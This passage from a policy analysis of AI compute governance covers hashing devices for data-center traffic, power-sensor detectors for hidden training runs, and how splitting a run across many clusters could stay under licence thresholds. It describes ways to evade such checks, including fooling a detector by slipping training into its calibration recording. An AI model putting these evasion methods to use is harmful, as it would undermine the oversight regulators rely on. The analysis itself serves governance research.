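Letting a verifier check records without reading them can reduce the risk of exposing confidential data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that sits on every cable between a data center and the outside world. It turns all the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal its content. The verifier keeps the hashes and can later pick some at random, requiring the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the verifier. Checking 3,200 records would give a 96%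 chance of catching an operator that had falsified one in a thousand. A simple optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can check that it contains only hashes.

The device wouldn't prevent a hidden run, but it would make the resulting model hard to send out unnoticed. It is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device also relies on guards or cameras to make sure there are no other cables and that nobody walks out with the model on a disk, so the host country's consent remains essential.

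Military and intelligence agencies are likely to refuse even this. At sensitive sites, the draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors stayed outside some former missile factories but could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles. At a data center, inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter.

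This reply is only partly convincing. A missile has to leave the factory before it is any use, whereas a military could train a model and use it inside the same building. A government that wanted to break the agreement would also choose its most secret site. Lighter checks might be tolerable if the exempt sites were too small for a forbidden run, but if the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, even 1,000 H100s would be too many, because they could reach it in a month. A higher limit would allow a useful military exemption.

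### Tests of the technology

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as chips that count their own operations, were the least mature. He cites an estimate that on-chip methods need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough.

Some methods that use external sensors now have working prototypes. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. He trained a detector only on permitted activity, with the chip either idling or running a finished model, so that it would flag anything else. He then hid 188 short bursts of training among the permitted work. The detector found all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

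This is a good result, but detection would be much harder in a data center. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and didn't test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to fool the detector. If 10,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. They could ignore most of these by looking for alarms that occur on many chips at once, since a large run has to use many chips.

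The weak point is the recording of permitted work used to set the detector's alarm level. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to a half-hour recording, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. An operator could do the same unless inspectors knew exactly what the chips were running during the recording. Inspectors would therefore need access to both the building and the code at the start, even if they could rely on the sensor afterwards.

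Kimpson also describes two prototypes from 2026 that learned from examples of training and recognised it with 97% and 98% accuracy. Their detection rates fell below 50% against some disguises they hadn't seen before, although a second test brought one prototype back to at least 98%. Because the technology is immature, Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors more access. Inspectors can count chips and watch exits now, and use sensors as those improve.

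Greater access requires an agreement, and the United States and China have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Neither step gives inspectors access to a data center. Researchers are further along than the governments, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries to examine what they could realistically verify together.

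Nuclear inspections took a long time to arrange. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal for international control in 1946 to serious talks, then four more before the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency came into force. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding stricter ones later. A joint check of one declared run in a third country, such as the one in Abu Dhabi, would be a modest start, because neither the United States nor China would have to open a data center on its own soil to inspectors.

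## Training runs split across sites, customers and countries

A joint check in Abu Dhabi would be manageable because all the chips are in one place and one developer rents them. But a developer could spread a run over several sites, countries and contracts. Each host government might then see only a small cluster, and each operator might see only a small customer.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, where one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, where many contributors supply the computing power and nobody is in charge. Legal control can still be applied to distributed training, because there is a company to give orders to.

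### How separate sites train one model

The simplest way to split a run is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After every batch of data, the sites combine the changes they have computed and apply the same update to every copy. Each update is about as large as the model, so the sites normally need very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that computers with ordinary home connections would need about 5,000 years to exchange the updates for a model with 671 billion parameters.

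With newer methods, sites exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site can update its own copy of the model up to 500 times before the sites combine their results, which cuts the traffic about 500-fold. Sites can also send the numbers in a shorter, less precise form.

The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the same amount of computing achieves less, and this inefficiency grows with the number of sites. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending that trend suggests that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute to match a single site.

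### The largest split runs

Large companies already split training runs across sites. OpenAI used several data centers to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5, although Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between the data centers are not public. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Smaller customers can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that presents two data centers 83 km apart as one cluster. Singapore, Malaysia's southern Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam all lie within that distance of one another, so a cluster of this kind could span three countries.

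Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites connected by 4,800 km of optical fiber. The links would add at most five days to a 100-day run and less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power there, because a network has more points of failure and needs permits from more authorities.

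Splitting a run this way is not much of a problem for oversight, because each of the 23 sites would draw at least 300 megawatts, which no host government could overlook, and one company would presumably run them all. Training over the internet on many small clusters is harder to oversee. The table compares the largest public runs of that kind with some of Epoch AI's other estimates.

| Run or hypothetical network | Training compute in FLOP |
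|---|---|
| Largest public internet runs by the end of 2025 | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ |
| 100 days on a network as powerful as Folding@home, a volunteer science project, at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ |

The internet runs were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, but they had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030, mainly because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips, though it is more optimistic about the technology.

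These estimates are a year old. If training over the internet grew at the same pace in 2026, the largest public run would now be about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. This is an extrapolation, but regulators shouldn't assume the gap is still a thousandfold.

Some kinds of training are also easier to split than others. Developers now spend a lot of compute having a model attempt problems and then training it on the successful attempts, and computers in different places can generate the attempts with little communication between them. In INTELLECT-2, a project of this kind with more than 800 machines, the machines that produced the attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. An inspector at the site doing the updates would have seen about a fifth of the total compute.

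### The 43-cluster calculation

A cluster at the American licence threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, performs roughly 2.33 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. The number of such clusters needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore

10²⁶ ÷ (2.33 × 10²⁴) ≈ 43.

Together they would contain about 33,000 H100s. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, each rental would cost about $3.3 million and the whole run about $140 million. A large company could afford that, and 33,000 chips are only about 0.2% of the world total that Epoch AI estimated in December 2025. A shortage of chips alone wouldn't prevent a run of this size.

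Splitting the run causes two kinds of loss, the first of which is waiting time. In INTELLECT-1, one of the largest training runs conducted over the internet, participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging updates. At that ratio, the developer would need 51 clusters instead of 43, though newer methods can overlap most of the exchange with training.

The second loss, from copies drifting apart, is larger. If every eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, a run on *N* sites needs about *N*^0.195 times as much compute as a run on one. For 43 sites the factor is 2.1. The developer has to add sites to make up for this loss, but adding sites also increases it. Solving *N* = 43 × *N*^0.195 gives a total of about 107 sites.

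| Length of run | Clusters needed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP | Clusters needed to match a single-site run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 43 | about 107 |
| 180 days | 22 | about 45 |
| 1 year | 11 | about 19 |

The table leaves out waiting time. Training at 8-bit precision would have the same effect as doubling the length of the run. The last column is rough because it extends a trend from experiments with eight sites, and better methods could reduce the loss.

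Extra time helps the developer more than anything else in this calculation. With a year, it needs fewer than a fifth as many clusters as with 90 days, but by then competitors with a single large site would have had their models for nine months.

The penalty for splitting a run also grows with the run's size. Matching Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 790 threshold-sized clusters, or 600,000 H100s, compared with about 160,000 at one site. A developer could plausibly reach 10²⁶ FLOP by splitting a run, but this was already a very expensive way to train a frontier model in 2025, and frontier runs have presumably grown since.

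The difference between the two columns also matters legally. California's threshold counts the operations in a run, regardless of how much they improve the model. A 43-cluster run would therefore reach 10²⁶ operations and come under the law, even though the resulting model might be no better than one trained at a single site with half the compute.

### Adding up compute by site or by parent company

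If a host country required a licence only above 12 million TPP, none of the 43 clusters would need one as long as each stayed just below the threshold. If the country lowered the threshold to a tenth of that level, or about 76 H100s, a developer would need around 1,900 clusters instead of 107 to match the 90-day run. The number rises more than tenfold because the loss from splitting grows with the number of sites. But universities and hospitals also have clusters of 76 chips, so officials would have far more licences to process, nearly all of them for harmless work.

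The alternative is to add up all the chips that one ultimate parent company rents, wherever they are. The November 2026 rule comes close, but its 12 million TPP is a total for one data center or a group of "linked data centers", not for one parent company. The AI Diffusion Rule set limits for corporate families but left out rented chips.

The linked-data-center clause would clearly cover an operator that provided all 43 clusters on its own network. Morrison Foerster says digital links count, so the sites don't need a dedicated cable.

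The outcome is much less clear when the sites belong to unconnected operators. A training run keeps a copy of the same model at every site, so BIS could argue that the customer has linked the sites by replicating data. An operator could reply that its data center has no arrangement with the others and that its customer is only using the internet. Even if BIS won that argument, the licence requirement depends on knowledge, so an operator that didn't know about the other 42 clusters would have a good defence.

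The clause could also cover too much. Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centers to balance workloads and keep backups. If those connections make the data centers "linked", a company might have to add up small rentals in a dozen countries even though nobody is training a model across them.

The available descriptions also differ on whose compute counts toward the total. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes "companies". The Bureau of Industry and Security uses both terms in its introduction to the rule. If a data center rented 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, their combined 15.8 million TPP would exceed the threshold, but each company's 1.6 million would not.

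The next table shows whether a run on 43 clusters, each just below the threshold, would exceed it under each method of counting.

| Arrangement | Count per site | Count across "linked data centers" | Count by ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator with networked sites, one customer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Many operators, one customer | No | Unclear | Yes, if one government receives all the rental records |
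| Many operators, several subsidiaries of one group | No | Unclear | Yes, if that government also knows who owns the subsidiaries |
| Many independent contributors | No | Unclear | No, because they have no common parent |

Counting compute by parent company is the better method in theory, but no provider can do it alone, because each knows only its own contracts. Kryś and colleagues think that a run divided among providers will be hard to detect unless the providers share information, and that customer checks and workload monitoring are not developing fast enough. Tan makes a related argument that, under rules aimed only at Chinese renters, compliance staff may never see a customer's total compute if its ownership is unclear and it can spread work over several clusters.

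A government could collect the rental records itself. Malaysia could collect them from operators in Malaysia, but it would miss clusters in Thailand or Japan. The United States could cover more clusters by ordering American operators to report and making reports a condition of chip licences for foreign operators. This would raise considerable privacy and trade-secret objections, since it would create a worldwide list of who rents AI compute.

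Laws that apply to the developer avoid some of these difficulties. The EU's AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to train a model, so a developer has the same duties whether it used one site or 43. Splitting the run still makes the developer's compute figure harder to check, because the bills needed to confirm it are spread across many providers and perhaps many countries.

### Stopping a run with no single site

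If Malaysia closed one of the 43 clusters, the run would lose about 2% of its computing power and could continue. The power to shut a building is the strongest argument for relying on location, but it would have little effect on this run unless many host countries acted together. A government with authority over the developer could still stop the whole run with one order.

In a fully decentralised run, there would be no one to receive that order. The participants' computers would coordinate directly, check each other's work and carry on when some dropped out. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network could leave governments with no obvious point at which to intervene, but no training project had become fully decentralised when they wrote in July 2025. The start-ups working on it had raised about $145 million, and governments can easily use nationality jurisdiction to regulate a company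 with investors, staff and a headquarters.

Some host countries may welcome split training. Kryś and colleagues suggest that several countries could train a model together while each kept its data within its own borders. Each government would have full authority over its own part of the run, which is closer to what many of them mean by sovereignty than renting compute from an American cloud provider.

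### Does splitting defeat compute governance?

Some developers of decentralised systems hope that decentralised training will at least weaken compute governance. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents it as a direct attack on the bottleneck that makes compute governance powerful. The argument holds only if developers can break the training of capable models into pieces small enough for consumer hardware, which is a large assumption.

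Ansari discusses a more general objection by Mueller, who considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. This overstates the difficulty for current frontier models, which need specialised chips from a few suppliers. Ansari gives a more measured warning that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically.

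Others are less alarmed, as the title of Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests. Kryś and colleagues point out that new methods change how developers can arrange their chips but don't reduce the number they need. Big companies can adopt any useful method themselves and will still have more hardware, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant. Epoch AI also expects the largest runs to stay in big data centers, but concludes that rules based on those data centers reliably cover only models above a certain size, because smaller ones can be trained over the internet.

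The more optimistic view seems right about frontier models that companies train openly, because those companies choose the cheapest arrangement, which is a few enormous sites. It is less reassuring if training is strictly limited, because some developers would then accept a large loss of efficiency to get around the limit. Scher and Thiergart make this point about international agreements and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers, perhaps with 5,000 chips, and that governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret sites.

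How much splitting matters depends on where governments set the compute limit. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer would have to assemble dozens of threshold-sized clusters, and each additional contract is another chance for someone to notice. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far easier to evade. A single cluster of 760 H100s could reach it in 39 days, and the largest active internet training network that Epoch AI found in late 2025 could have done so in 13 days.
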